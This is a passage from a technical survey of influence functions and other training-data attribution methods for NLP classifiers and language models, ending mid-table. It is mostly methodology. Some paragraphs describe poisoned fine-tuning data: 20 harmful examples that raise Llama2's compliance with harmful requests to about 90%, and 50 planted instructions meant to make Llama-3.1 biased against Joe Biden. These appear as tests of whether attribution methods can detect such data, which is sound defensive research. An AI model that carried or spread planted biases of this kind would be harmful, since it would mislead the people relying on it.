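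Han and colleagues concluded that influence functions behave reliably for BERT on both tasks. The test supports only the narrower claim that the top tenth of the ranking contains examples that matter as a group. It can't show whether the order within that tenth or any single score is right. The random control is also lenient. Most of the strongest proponents probably carry the predicted label, so deleting 1,000 of them makes that label rarer in the training data, which could lower confidence regardless of which examples were deleted. A random tenth of the examples with the same label would have been a fairer comparison.

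Later tests are stricter. *LoRIF* (2026) deletes single examples from the training data of a small GPT-2 model and averages the effect over 50 training seeds. It picks the examples at random before computing any scores, so the result doesn't depend only on the highest-ranked examples. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes that several recent studies of large language models found that influence scores only weakly matched the effects of deletion.

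### Comparison with word saliency

Han and colleagues then asked whether influence functions and saliency maps explain a prediction the same way. Their saliency score for a word is $-\nabla_{e}\ell \cdot e$, where $e$ is the word's embedding vector and $\ell$ is the loss for the predicted label. A positive score means the word supports the prediction.

Saliency methods score words and influence functions score training examples, so they can only be compared indirectly. In one experiment, Han and colleagues looked up the training examples that contain the test input's most positively salient word and have the predicted label. In sentiment analysis, these examples had higher influence than those containing a word of median saliency, but in natural language inference they had lower influence.

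In another experiment, they deleted one word from the test input, recomputed the influence scores, and counted how many of the top training examples stayed in place. Deleting the word that most supports a prediction should change the ranking most.

| Deleted word | Sentiment, top 0.1% | Sentiment, top 1% | Inference, top 0.1% | Inference, top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most positive saliency | 65.2% | 72.0% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
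| Median saliency | 84.2% | 89.1% | 79.3% | 84.0% |
| Most negative saliency | 75.6% | 82.4% | 33.0% | 40.9% |

The expectation holds for sentiment, but for inference, deleting the word that supposedly counts against the prediction changes the ranking most. The two methods disagree mainly about sign. Deleting a strongly salient word of either sign changes the inference ranking far more than deleting a median one, so both methods pick out some of the same words as important. The experiment doesn't show which method is right. The overlap rates are compatible with Han and colleagues' view that influence functions suit inference better, but they don't establish it.

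### HANS and the word-overlap shortcut

The 30 inference pairs came from HANS, a dataset built to catch classifiers that predict entailment whenever all the words of the hypothesis also occur in the premise. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models trained on MNLI do this. "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor", but a model that only checks for shared words will predict that it does.

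HANS contains 30,000 pairs generated from 30 templates. In every pair, all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise, and half the pairs are entailments. The templates fall into three groups, in which the hypothesis reuses words from the premise, repeats an unbroken stretch of it, or repeats a complete grammatical unit such as a clause. BERT scored 84% on MNLI. On HANS, it scored 95%, 99% and 98% on the entailments in the three groups, but 16%, 4% and 16% on the other pairs, where guessing would give 50%. BERT misclassified every pair in which the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object.

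The training data are a plausible cause. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 MNLI training pairs that fit the overlap rule and only 261 that break it. In 133 of those 261, only the premise contains a negation, so a model can handle them with a separate negation rule. When the researchers added 30,000 new pairs built from the HANS templates, BERT's accuracy on HANS rose to almost 100%. Ordinary fine-tuning still produces the shortcut. *UNMASK* (2026) reports 9.5% accuracy for BERT on the non-entailed pairs that merely reuse words, and about 55% for the best debiasing method it compares.

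### Measuring reliance on overlap for a single prediction

Accuracy on HANS measures a model's average behavior, but Han and colleagues wanted to know whether a model relied on the shortcut for a particular prediction. They reasoned that if it did, the training examples with the most influence on that prediction should also have high word overlap.

For one test pair, each training example supplies two numbers. One is its influence score $s$, rescaled so that the scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The other is its overlap rate $o$, the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise. Han and colleagues fitted a parabola to the 10,000 points:

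$$o \approx a s^2 + b s + c$$

The squared term is there because an overlapping training pair should be a strong proponent of an entailment prediction if it is labelled entailment, and a strong opponent if it is labelled non-entailment. Overlap should therefore be high at both ends of the ranking and low in the middle, which makes $a$ positive. If overlap is unrelated to influence, $a$ should be close to zero.

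| Test pairs | Coefficient for overlap | Coefficient for negation |
|---|---|---|
| HANS, predicted entailment | +0.00328 | |
| HANS, predicted non-entailment | +0.00330 | |
| 50 ordinary MNLI pairs | +0.00065 | |
| HANS entailments, original | +0.00305 | −0.00113 |
| The same pairs, hypothesis negated | +0.00053 | +0.00027 |

These coefficients look small because they multiply a squared score. If overlap runs from 0 to 1 and we ignore the linear term, a coefficient of 0.0033 means that a training example ten standard deviations from the mean has about 33 percentage points more overlap than one at the mean. For ordinary MNLI pairs, the difference is 6.5 points.

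The last two rows come from an experiment with competing cues. Han and colleagues took HANS entailment pairs and negated the hypotheses by hand, changing "the lawyers saw the professor" to "the lawyers did not see the professor", for example. The overlap coefficient fell to about a sixth of its original value. The coefficient for negation, computed in the same way, changed from negative to positive. Training examples with negation, previously among the least influential, moved somewhat closer to the ends of the ranking.

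It is less clear that the coefficient measures reliance. Its value is practically the same whether BERT predicts entailment or not, so it can't be used to distinguish predictions that follow the shortcut from those that don't. Han and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model detects the overlap in both cases. A simpler explanation is that influential training examples resemble the test pair, and HANS pairs have complete overlap while most ordinary pairs don't. Han and colleagues call the pattern a necessary but not sufficient condition for the model to have used the artifact.

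The measure also requires researchers to have a particular artifact in mind. Pezeshkpour, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, object that Han and colleagues knew in advance which one to look for. In a small study, they planted artifacts in film reviews and asked nine graduate students to find them. Students who saw only the influential training reviews identified 3.7% of the artifacts, and those who saw highlighted words in the test review identified 31.6%. Highlighting words inside the influential training reviews raised the share to 47.0%.

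### Similarity as a cheap substitute

Comparing the summary vectors that the classifier produces for each text is a way to retrieve relevant training examples with much less computation. Pezeshkpour, Jain and colleagues had tested this in another 2021 paper, *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*, which ranked the training examples of SST-2 and MNLI classifiers by similarity and by several gradient-based scores.

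Influence rankings computed over BERT's top five layers correlated highly with those from the head alone, and leaving out the Hessian barely changed the order. The Hessian's small effect may be partly due to the approximation, because this study too used LiSSA with a large scaling factor, which pulls the result towards the plain dot product. Similarity rankings correlated only modestly with these gradient-based rankings.

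To see which rankings were more useful, the researchers deleted the top 50 or top 500 training examples for each of 50 test inputs and retrained the model. They also repeated Han and colleagues' search for word overlap, using HANS pairs that the model had wrongly classified as entailment. All the gradient scores in this table use only the head.

| Ranking | SST-2, 50 deleted | SST-2, 500 deleted | MNLI, 50 deleted | MNLI, 500 deleted | Overlap in top 10 |
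|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.03 | −0.02 | −0.04 | −0.03 | 0.40 |
| Euclidean similarity | −0.03 | −0.54 | −0.10 | −0.27 | 0.57 |
| Cosine similarity | −0.07 | −0.43 | −0.09 | −0.31 | 0.56 |
| Influence function | −0.05 | −0.53 | −0.04 | −0.41 | 0.44 |
| Gradient dot product | −0.06 | −0.52 | −0.02 | −0.45 | 0.44 |
| Gradient cosine | −0.08 | −0.53 | −0.03 | −0.28 | 0.56 |

The first four columns of figures give the average change in the probability of the predicted label. Similarity does about as well as influence on SST-2. On MNLI, it does better with 50 deletions, where influence functions are no better than chance, but worse with 500. Deleting 500 of the 6,920 SST-2 sentences lowered confidence about nine times as much as deleting 1,000 of 10,000 did in Han and colleagues' test. The two groups trained their models differently, and the size of the effect evidently depends heavily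 on training details.

The last column weakens the case for using plain influence scores to find artifacts. The ten strongest proponents had an average overlap of 0.44, barely above the 0.40 for random training pairs, while similarity and the gradient cosine reached 0.56 or more. As in Pruthi and colleagues' Wikipedia classifier, a few badly fitted training examples rank at the top for almost any test input. When Pezeshkpour and colleagues used training examples as test inputs, the gradient cosine ranked the example itself first in more than 90% of cases, while the influence function did so in fewer than 1%.

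Other language models show the same problem. Yu, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Revealing the Parametric Knowledge of Language Models*, fine-tuned three small models from the OPT, Pythia and BLOOM families as classifiers and computed influence from the head. For BLOOM on MNLI, only 30 of the 10,000 training examples appeared in any top-ten list. In the HANS test, the top ten examples for OPT and BLOOM had less word overlap than random ones (0.137 and 0.131 against 0.162, on a different scale from the table above). The usefulness of influence scores for finding this artifact has therefore been confirmed only for versions that normalise the gradient.

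### Bringing down the cost

Han and colleagues' ten minutes applied to 10,000 training examples. Guo, Rajani and colleagues (2020), in *FastIF*, worked with all 393,000 MNLI examples and a BERT with 14.7 million trainable parameters, and a full search for one test input took them more than two hours. They reduced this to about a minute and a half in three steps:

- A nearest-neighbour search over the summary vectors selects 1,000 candidates, and only these get an influence score. This brings the time down to 11 minutes.
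- LiSSA runs on single examples instead of large batches, and averaging several independent runs reduces the noise. The time falls to 3 minutes.
- Four graphics cards share the independent runs, which halves the time again.

FastIF's fast scores had a correlation above 0.99 with the full ones for the candidates it scored, which are training texts that resemble the test input. But the nearest-neighbour search that selects these candidates discards many influential examples. It found close to 60% of the most influential examples when it kept 50,000 candidates, and about 20% when it kept 5,000. The share can't be higher with 1,000 candidates, so FastIF may miss most of the strongest influences.

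Guo and colleagues used the faster computation to correct model errors. They computed influence scores for a small batch of HANS pairs, trained the model for a few more steps on the MNLI examples that helped those pairs most, and repeated this. Accuracy on HANS rose by more than 5.8% on average, about 2.5% more than when they trained on the HANS batch directly. On the pairs that only reuse words, the loss fell but accuracy did not improve.

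Later methods work on much larger models. *Toward Efficient Influence Function* (2025) compresses the gradients with dropout, which keeps only a random subset of their entries, and applies influence functions to a fully fine-tuned language model with 6.9 billion parameters, more than 200 times as many as Han and colleagues trained.

### Training a model to ignore a spurious feature

An influence score is itself a function of the model's parameters, so training can change it. Han and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Influence Tuning*, used this to make a classifier rely less on a known spurious feature. They start from one training example, the probe, and draw two small groups of other examples with the same label. Group $A$ shares the probe's spurious feature and group $B$ doesn't. If the model ignores the feature, both groups should influence the probe equally, so the method penalises the squared difference:

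$$\mathcal{J} = \left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in A} I(i, \text{probe}) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in B} I(i, \text{probe})\right)^2$$

Here $I$ is the cosine of the two per-example gradients. Training alternates between ordinary steps on the labels and steps that reduce $\mathcal{J}$. These last steps require a lot of computation because they differentiate a function of gradients.

A variant that takes less computation uses only the row of the head for the shared label. The gradient for that row is $(p_y - 1)\,c$, where $p_y$ is the probability of that label and $c$ is the example's summary vector. Dividing the gradient by its length removes the factor $p_y - 1$ except for its sign, which is the same for both examples. The score is then the cosine of the two summary vectors, and ordinary back-propagation is enough. Han and Tsvetkov call this embedding tuning, although it adjusts the similarity of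 summary vectors and does not specifically target the embedding table.

They tested both versions on two artificial tasks. In TextLen, BERT has to tell short sentences from long ones, and each sentence starts with "Negative." or "Positive.", which matches the class in 90% of the training sentences and half of the test sentences. In MSGS, the class depends on whether the main verb ends in "-ing", while the order of "the" and "a" matches the class in 99.7% of the training sentences and 66.7% of the test sentences. The baseline was adversarial training, which penalises the model if a second classifier can recover the spurious feature from the model's summary vectors.

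| Training method | TextLen accuracy | MSGS accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 76.0% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial training | 78.4% | 83.4% |
| Influence tuning | 80.5% | 88.2% |
| Embedding tuning | 82.2% | 87.5% |
| Spurious feature removed from the data | 85.0% | not tested |

Over five random seeds, both versions beat ordinary fine-tuning by a statistically significant margin on both tasks. On TextLen, the gap in influence between the two groups ended at 0.035, compared with 0.093 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.019 for a model trained without the prefixes. The gap dropped almost to zero after each round of influence tuning, then partly returned during the ordinary fine-tuning steps that followed.

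The success of the version that needs less computation suggests that much of the benefit comes from rearranging the summary vectors, which doesn't require the full gradients. Both versions require someone to name the spurious feature and mark which examples have it. When Han and Tsvetkov marked only 5% of the TextLen sentences, influence tuning averaged 78.2%, about the same as adversarial training with every sentence marked. The 78.2% average excludes any runs that failed to fit the training data.

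## What makes an influence score correct

On MNLI, Pezeshkpour and colleagues found that similarity rankings did better than influence functions when they deleted 50 training examples and worse when they deleted 500. Researchers hold influence scores to at least four standards, and a score that meets one can fail another, so neither result settles which ranking is correct.

### Four standards

Leave-one-out retraining is the direct comparison that influence functions estimate: the test loss with and without a single training example.

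Group removal deletes many examples at once, usually the strongest proponents, as Han and colleagues did with a tenth of BERT's training data. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) use a stricter version in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*. For each of 100 correctly classified test examples, they delete the top-ranked proponents, retrain with several random seeds, and check whether the new models misclassify the example on average.

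The linear datamodeling score, or LDS, uses random groups instead of top-ranked ones. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, introduced it. They draw random subsets $S_1, \dots, S_M$ of the training data, all of the same size, and retrain the model on each. The method's prediction for a subset is the sum of its members' influence scores. The LDS is the rank correlation $\rho$ between outcomes and predictions:

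$$\text{LDS} = \rho\Big(\big\{\bar f(S_j)\big\}_{j=1}^{M},\; \big\{\textstyle\sum_{m \in S_j} I(m, \text{test})\big\}_{j=1}^{M}\Big)$$

Here $\bar f(S_j)$ measures the model's output on the test example after training on $S_j$, such as the log-probability of the correct label. Most later work averages it over several seeds. An LDS of 1 means the method ranked all the subsets correctly, and 0 means its ranking was no better than chance. The reported LDS is an average over many test examples. Bae and colleagues use 100 subsets and retrain between 5 and 100 times on each.

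Retrieval tests check whether the top-ranked training examples share a class or some other property with the test example. They need no retraining, so they take far less compute than the other three tests.

### The standards applied to the eight reviews

The toy model of eight one-word reviews shows how these standards differ. The test example is again a positive "good" review, with a loss of 0.288. The prediction for a group is the sum of the predictions for its members.

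| Removed "good" reviews | Predicted change in test loss | True change |
|---|---|---|
| One positive | +0.083 | +0.118 |
| Two positive | +0.167 | +0.405 |
| All three positive | +0.250 | no upper limit |
| The negative one | −0.250 | −0.288 |
| The negative one and one positive | −0.167 | −0.288 |
| The negative one and two positive | −0.083 | −0.288 |

Removing one of the three positive reviews has little effect, because the other two still support the prediction. Removing two has more than three times the effect of removing one. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (K and Søgaard, 2021) illustrates the same problem with two neighbouring points near a decision boundary. Deleting either point alone barely moves the boundary, but deleting both moves it completely. Both points would therefore look unimportant if judged by their leave-one-out scores.

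The LDS doesn't detect errors in the size of predicted changes. Of the six ways to choose two of the four "good" reviews, three give two positive reviews, and a model trained on any of these subsets has a test loss of zero. The other three give one positive and one negative review, and a loss of 0.693. The summed influence scores are 1.33 for the first kind and −1.33 for the second, so the order is right and the LDS is 1, even though some of the predicted changes in the table are less than half the true ones. Adding the same constant to every influence score can change the signs of some scores, but it doesn't change the LDS because all subsets have the same size. The LDS therefore can't show whether a method has correctly told proponents from opponents.

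Retrieval by class conflicts more sharply with the other standards. The positive "dull" review has the same label as the test review, so a method that ranks it first meets this standard, yet removing it changes nothing. Removing the negative "good" review, which has the other label, has the largest finite effect of any single removal. K and Søgaard make this objection in general terms, arguing that a model that learns to recognise strings containing the letter "a" needs examples without the letter just as much as examples with it.

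### Poor retrieval in large language models

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) conclude that they mostly do not, based largely on retrieval tests. They used LoRA to fine-tune two seven-billion-parameter chat models, Llama2 and Mistral. One task was to name the emotion in a sentence, with 1,000 examples and five emotions. The others were to transform a sentence in one of ten ways, to solve one of ten kinds of arithmetic problem, and to answer a mixture of harmless and harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of test inputs for which the top-ranked training example belonged to the same class as the input.

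| Method | Emotion, Llama2 | Emotion, Mistral | Sentence changes, Llama2 | Arithmetic, Llama2 | Harmful requests, Llama2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | 26.7 | 43.8 | 14.0 | 98.0 | 0.1 |
| LiSSA | 27.2 | 43.7 | 15.0 | 98.0 | 0.3 |
| DataInf | 33.2 | 35.5 | 39.0 | 99.0 | 7.3 |
| Representation similarity | 88.5 | 92.2 | 100 | 100 | 97.7 |

DataInf approximates influence functions and was designed for LoRA. Representation similarity compares the model's internal vectors for two texts and uses no gradients. With five equally common emotions, random choice would score 20%, so the influence methods did only slightly better than chance on Llama2. For the last column, 20 of about 250 training examples were harmful.

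Li and colleagues offer three explanations. The first is approximation error. They argue that the Hessian of a LoRA model has low rank, so that its damped inverse is close to a multiple of the identity matrix:

$$(H + \lambda I)^{-1} \approx \frac{1}{\lambda} I$$

Influence functions reduce to gradient dot products if the damping $\lambda$ is much larger than the curvature $h$ in every direction where the training gradients lie, because the damped inverse $1/(h + \lambda)$ is then close to $1/\lambda$. This would be consistent with the nearly equal results for LiSSA and the dot product. A low-rank Gauss–Newton matrix alone isn't enough. A softmax model's training gradients lie entirely in directions where that matrix has some curvature, so the many flat directions don't affect the scores.

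Their second explanation is that fine-tuning doesn't reach a clear minimum. They computed scores at successive checkpoints and found that influence methods stayed inaccurate and unstable as the loss levelled off, while representation similarity remained accurate throughout.

Li and colleagues consider the most fundamental problem with influence functions to be that they measure changes in parameters, which need not reflect changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama2 on harmless data moved its parameters by a distance of 0.13 and changed the rate at which it complied with harmful requests by 0.24 percentage points. Fine-tuning on harmful data moved them equally far but changed the rate by 90.71 points. However, the influence score multiplies the parameter change by the test gradient, so it also depends on direction, and two equally long steps can have very different scores. The experiment therefore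 shows that distance is a poor measure of behavioural change, which is a weaker claim than the one Li and colleagues make.

### Does a shared class imply an effect?

Low retrieval rates do not necessarily mean that the influence scores are wrong, because a training sentence can share a test sentence's class without affecting the model's prediction for it. Bae and colleagues note that the connection between detecting classes and predicting retraining outcomes is often unclear. An influence method could rank sentences about another emotion first and still correctly predict what the model would do without them.

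Li and colleagues partly tested this by pooling the training examples that each method ranked highest for the validation inputs and fine-tuning new models on each subset alone. On the emotion and sentence-change tasks, the subsets chosen by representation similarity produced more accurate models than those chosen by influence. On arithmetic, all the subsets did about as well as the full data. These results count against the reply, but training on a subset is different from removing examples. It shows which examples are enough to teach the task, while an influence score describes the effect of a small change to the full training set. A method that keeps returning the same few badly fitted examples would also produce a narrow subset.

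The harmful requests provide a better test, because the cause of the behaviour is known. Llama2 complied with 0.48% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on harmless data alone, and with 90.48% when 20 harmful examples were mixed in. Those 20 examples clearly had an effect as a group, yet the gradient dot product and LiSSA almost never ranked one of them first. For a request about insider trading, DataInf's top example was about recycling paper, and LiSSA's was an explanation of linear regression. Each harmful example may matter little on its own, since the other 19 have much the same effect, but that doesn't justify these scores, because it is hard to see why advice on recycling would matter more.

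Park and colleagues computed the linear datamodeling score (LDS) for BERT fine-tuned on QNLI, where the model decides whether a sentence answers a question. Neither the influence functions they tested nor representation similarity predicted the results of retraining well. At least on a text classifier, similarity can be excellent at finding related texts and still be a poor predictor of what the model would do without them.

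TRAK, the method Park and colleagues propose, did much better on the same classifier. It treats the trained network as a logistic regression whose inputs are randomly projected gradients of the model's output, and averages the result over several trained models. Since TRAK also uses gradients, the older methods' failure on BERT does not mean that gradients fail in general. TRAK could also match datamodels with 100 to 1,000 times less computation. Datamodels fit scores directly to the outcomes of thousands of retrained models.

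### Better curvature and better scores

If approximation error is part of the problem, a better estimate of the Hessian should raise the LDS. Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Better Hessians Matter* on networks small enough that they could compute the Hessian itself. They trained fully connected networks with one to eight layers on 8-by-8-pixel images of digits. For each setting, they trained 5,000 models, 50 on each of 100 random halves of the training data.

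The exact Hessian gave the highest LDS, usually followed in order by the Gauss–Newton matrix, the Gauss–Newton matrix without its cross-layer terms, EK-FAC and K-FAC. The next table shows how much each step from the exact Hessian to K-FAC contributes to the total drop in LDS for an eight-layer network.

| Step | After 10 epochs | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the Hessian by Gauss–Newton | 72% | 19% | 5% |
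| Ignore links between layers | 13% | 26% | 47% |
| Use EK-FAC within each layer | −2% | 30% | 9% |
| Drop EK-FAC's eigenvalue correction | 18% | 24% | 39% |

The first step is least accurate early in training because the term that Gauss–Newton omits is weighted by the model's errors, which shrink as training continues. A fine-tuned BERT fits most of its training examples well, so the omitted term may be small there too. The last step made little difference in Sindlinger and colleagues' language models. Hong and colleagues did not test transformers, and they caution that attention and embeddings give these models a different curvature.

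Wang and colleagues found the same general pattern on larger models with their iterative method, ASTRA. ASTRA reached an LDS of around 0.5 in many settings, and averaging over several trained models often raised this to 0.6. The settings included tabular regression, three image datasets, and GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. Finding the true outcomes for GPT-2 took 1,000 fine-tuning runs.

Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) used the *Bergson* software library to compare four methods on GPT-2 fine-tuned on similar text, with 50 test passages and 400 retrained models.

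| Method | What it uses | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | every step of the training run | 0.983 |
| SOURCE | a few segments of the run, with gradients and curvature held constant in each | 0.387 |
| EK-FAC | the final model | 0.257 |
| TrackStar | the final model, with compressed gradients | 0.184 |

MAGIC differentiates the test loss through the entire training run with respect to the weight of each training example. Like influence functions, it uses derivatives and adds up the scores of individual examples to predict a group's effect. Its almost perfect LDS therefore implies that neither practice explains why EK-FAC did so poorly in this experiment. EK-FAC doesn't accurately account for how training turned the data into parameters, and a better Hessian at the final checkpoint would fix only part of this. MAGIC needs the saved states of the training run and a separate backward pass through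 it for each test loss, so it is feasible for someone who fine-tunes a classifier themselves but not for someone who downloads one.

None of these three comparisons includes a text classifier. The GPT-2 models predict the next word, and the others classify images or predict numbers. The evidence on BERT-type classifiers comes from Park and colleagues and from Bae and colleagues. Bae and colleagues developed SOURCE and tested it on BERT with SST-2, QNLI and RTE, a small inference dataset. Across their image, text and regression tasks, SOURCE predicted retraining outcomes better than the existing methods they compared it with, especially when training had stopped early. The benefit of modelling the training run thus extends to text classification. It is still unknown whether a more exact Hessian alone would help as much on BERT.

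### Removing a grammatical construction from the training data

Sindlinger and colleagues combined retrieval with retraining. They picked a property, such as a grammatical construction, and trained one GPT-2-type model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without the sentences that had that property. They kept only the test sentences that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. The removed sentences, as a group, had made a difference to these test sentences, so a good influence method should rank the removed sentences highly.

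The models learned from 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens of text. One property was the use of words such as "anymore", which normally need a negation, as in "I'm not playing anymore" rather than "I'm playing anymore". The largest model preferred the correct sentence in 86% of such pairs, and the filtered version did so in 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Sindlinger and colleagues ranked training sentences by how much more they influenced the correct sentence than the incorrect one. They then counted how many of the top ten had the property. With the best influence method, the share was as follows:

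| Property | Share of the top ten |
|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | up to 86% |
| Words that need a negation, and question word order | up to 51% |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself" | up to 30% |
| World knowledge, such as capitals | up to 35% |

K-FAC did best on all the grammatical properties and the plain gradient comparison did worst, which agrees with the curvature studies. But BM25, a keyword search that uses no model, perfectly retrieved the sentences with "himself" and "herself". Even in this design, high retrieval and a large effect don't go together. Retrieval was most successful for "there are", the one construction for which removing the sentences did not push the largest models' accuracy down to chance.

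The remaining top sentences may still be relevant despite the low shares, since many contained part of the pattern. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" can help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". For world knowledge, 66% of the top ten sentences in the Wikipedia model mentioned one of the two things in the fact, and only 19% mentioned both. Sindlinger and colleagues did not retrain without these partial matches, so their data can't show whether the matches had an effect. In parallel work they cite, Dai and colleagues studied 15 constructions and found that removing the most influential sentences that a filter had missed lowered accuracy more than removing random ones.

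This evidence applies only indirectly to text classifiers, because the models tested were trained from scratch to predict words. The ranking also required a matching incorrect sentence. For "anymore" and "himself", influence on the correct sentence alone was not enough to find the relevant training data. Each model was trained with only one random seed.

### When the random seed changes the answer

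K and Søgaard measured how much the randomness of training affects influence scores. They trained small convolutional networks on about 1,000 images of zeros and ones, changed one source of variation at a time, and compared how the training images ranked in pairs of runs. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings were identical.

| Score | Different initial weights | Different data order | Different batch size |
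|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Influence function | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| TracIn | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Representer points | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

In the first row, two runs of leave-one-out retraining hardly agreed on which images mattered, even though the method involves no approximation. K and Søgaard conclude that leave-one-out retraining can't serve as a gold standard. An influence function that disagreed with it might be wrong, or might describe a different run.

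A stable influence score can still be wrong. K and Søgaard planted mislabelled images with a hidden marker in a dataset of handwritten letters, and representer points failed to identify them as influential, even though they were among the most stable scores.

Averaging over seeds gives leave-one-out a clear meaning again, as the expected effect of removing an example. The difficulty is the number of runs. Suppose that the test loss varies between seeds with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and that removing the example changes its mean by $\delta$. With $R$ independent runs with the example and $R$ without it, the difference between the averages has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/R}$. For $\delta$ to be twice the standard error, we need

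$$R = 8\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

Measuring an effect a tenth as large as the variation between seeds requires 800 runs of each kind, and measuring one a hundredth as large requires 80,000. K and Søgaard averaged over 20 models, and the leave-one-out rankings from two such sets still correlated at only 0.13. Removing half the data has a much larger effect than removing one example, so the LDS can be measured with a few dozen seeds or fewer per subset.

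The images and networks in this experiment are very different from text and fine-tuned BERT, and at least one kind of score is more stable in language models. *Make Every Example Count* (2023) measured each training text's influence on its own loss in a question-answering model and a translation model. Rankings from two runs with different seeds, data order and batch size correlated at 0.73 to 0.95. A mislabelled or garbled text tends to fit badly in every run. This stability supports using such scores to find bad data, but not to explain individual predictions.

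*f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) accounts for variation between training runs by defining influence through a hypothesis test. An example's influence is how reliably someone could tell, from the test loss of one run, whether the example was in the training data. If the losses with and without the example follow normal distributions of equal width, this depends only on $\mu = \delta/\sigma$, where $\delta$ is the difference between the two means and $\sigma$ is the shared standard deviation. An example therefore has a large influence only if its effect is large relative to the variation between runs.

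Estimating $\mu$ directly would take hundreds of runs, so Panda and colleagues use gradient dot products collected during a single run. They fine-tuned the eight-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 on data that included 50 instructions written to make it negative about Joe Biden. Their method placed over 60% of these in the top fifth of its ranking, compared with 44% for LESS, a variant of TracIn. Across three seeds, its scores varied 64% less relative to their mean. Neither result measures the effect of removing the examples. The method also uses variation between the steps of one run to approximate variation between runs, and the two can differ considerably.

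## Crediting words inside a training example

An influence score applies to a whole training text, so it doesn't identify which words produced the effect. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *On Sample Based Explanation Methods for NLP*, point out that a prediction may depend on only one part of a long training text. Pezeshkpour and colleagues add that a reader given a list of influential texts must still work out what they have in common. Dividing a score among words requires defining what each word contributes, and the same word can support a prediction under one available definition and oppose it under another.

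### Editing a training text

Koh and Liang derived the effect of changing a training input from the same weighting device they used for deletion. Let $m$ be the original training example and $m'$ an edited version with the same label. Some weight $\epsilon$ moves from one to the other:

$$\hat\theta(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \; R(\theta) + \epsilon\,\ell_{m'}(\theta) - \epsilon\,\ell_m(\theta)$$

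At $\epsilon = 0$ the training set is unchanged, and at $\epsilon = 1/n$ the edited text has fully replaced the original. Differentiating as before gives

$$\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}(g_{m'} - g_m), \qquad \Delta \ell_{\text{test}} \approx \frac{1}{n}\big[I(m, \text{test}) - I(m', \text{test})\big]$$

The effect of an edit is therefore the influence of the original minus the influence of the edited version. In the toy model, suppose we change one of the three positive "good" reviews to read "dull". The original has a score of 0.667 for the positive "good" test review and the edited version 0, so the formula predicts that the test loss will rise by 0.083. Refitting the model gives a rise of 0.118, the same as for deleting the review.

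This derivation doesn't require the edit to be small, because only the weight $\epsilon$ varies continuously while the two versions of the text stay fixed. Halfway through, the training set contains half a copy of each version, rather than a text somewhere between "good" and "dull". The formula therefore holds for any replacement, with the same kind of error as for deletion, and Koh and Liang recommend it for discrete data such as text.

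Only their second version needs a continuous input. If $x$ is an image and $\delta$ a small change to its pixels, then

$$g_{m'} - g_m \approx \big[\nabla_x \nabla_\theta\, \ell_m\big]\,\delta$$

This derivative gives the sensitivity to every pixel at once, without computing a new gradient for each edit, and Koh and Liang used it to make their invisible changes to training images. In a text classifier, one can take the same derivative with respect to a word's embedding vector. But replacing "good" with "dull" is not a small change to that vector, so the derivative may predict the effect badly.

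### Three definitions applied to one review

Suppose the toy model receives a ninth training review, "good but dull", with a negative label. The review's weight is tiny, so the Hessian stays the same. The model has no parameter for "but", and the weights of "good" and "dull" cancel, so the probability of the positive class is 0.5 and the gradient is (0.5, 0.5). The new review's score for the positive test review "good" is (−0.25)(0.5) / 0.09375 = −1.33, so it is an opponent.

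One way to divide this score is to replace each word in turn. Meng, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Pair the Dots*, substitute a symbol for an unknown word and take the difference. Applied to the test loss, with $m_{\setminus t}$ for the text without its word at position $t$, their definition reads

$$I_t^{\text{replace}} = I(m, \text{test}) - I(m_{\setminus t}, \text{test})$$

Without "good", the review has no influence on the test review, so "good" gets the full −1.33. Without "dull", the review is a negative one whose only known word is "good", and its score is −2. The contribution of "dull" is therefore −1.33 − (−2) = +0.67. "Dull" counts as support for a positive prediction, even though it makes the review negative, because it makes the negative label less surprising. It reduces the model's error from 0.75 to 0.5, so the review counts less against "good".

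A second definition multiplies the word's input vector $e_t$ by $1 + \epsilon$ and takes the derivative:

$$I_t^{\text{scale}} = g_{\text{test}}^\top H^{-1}\, \frac{d}{d\epsilon} \nabla_\theta\, \ell_m \Big|_{e_t \to (1+\epsilon)e_t}$$

Here "good" gets −2.07 and "dull" gets +0.73. Scaling up "good" enlarges the input that the error multiplies. It also raises the predicted probability of the positive class, which enlarges the error.

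The third definition uses the fact that a linear layer's gradient is a sum over positions. Liu and colleagues note that keeping the terms of this sum separate allows attribution to single tokens. For one weight matrix, the share of position $t$ is

$$I_t^{\text{position}} = g_{\text{test}}^\top H^{-1} \operatorname{vec}\!\big(g_t\, a_t^\top\big)$$

where $a_t$ is again the layer's input at position $t$, $g_t$ the gradient with respect to its output, and vec arranges the matrix as one long vector. In the toy model, each word's share is the review's error multiplied by that word's own input. "Good" gets −1.33 and "dull" gets nothing.

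| Definition | "good" | "dull" | Sum | Extra computation per training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
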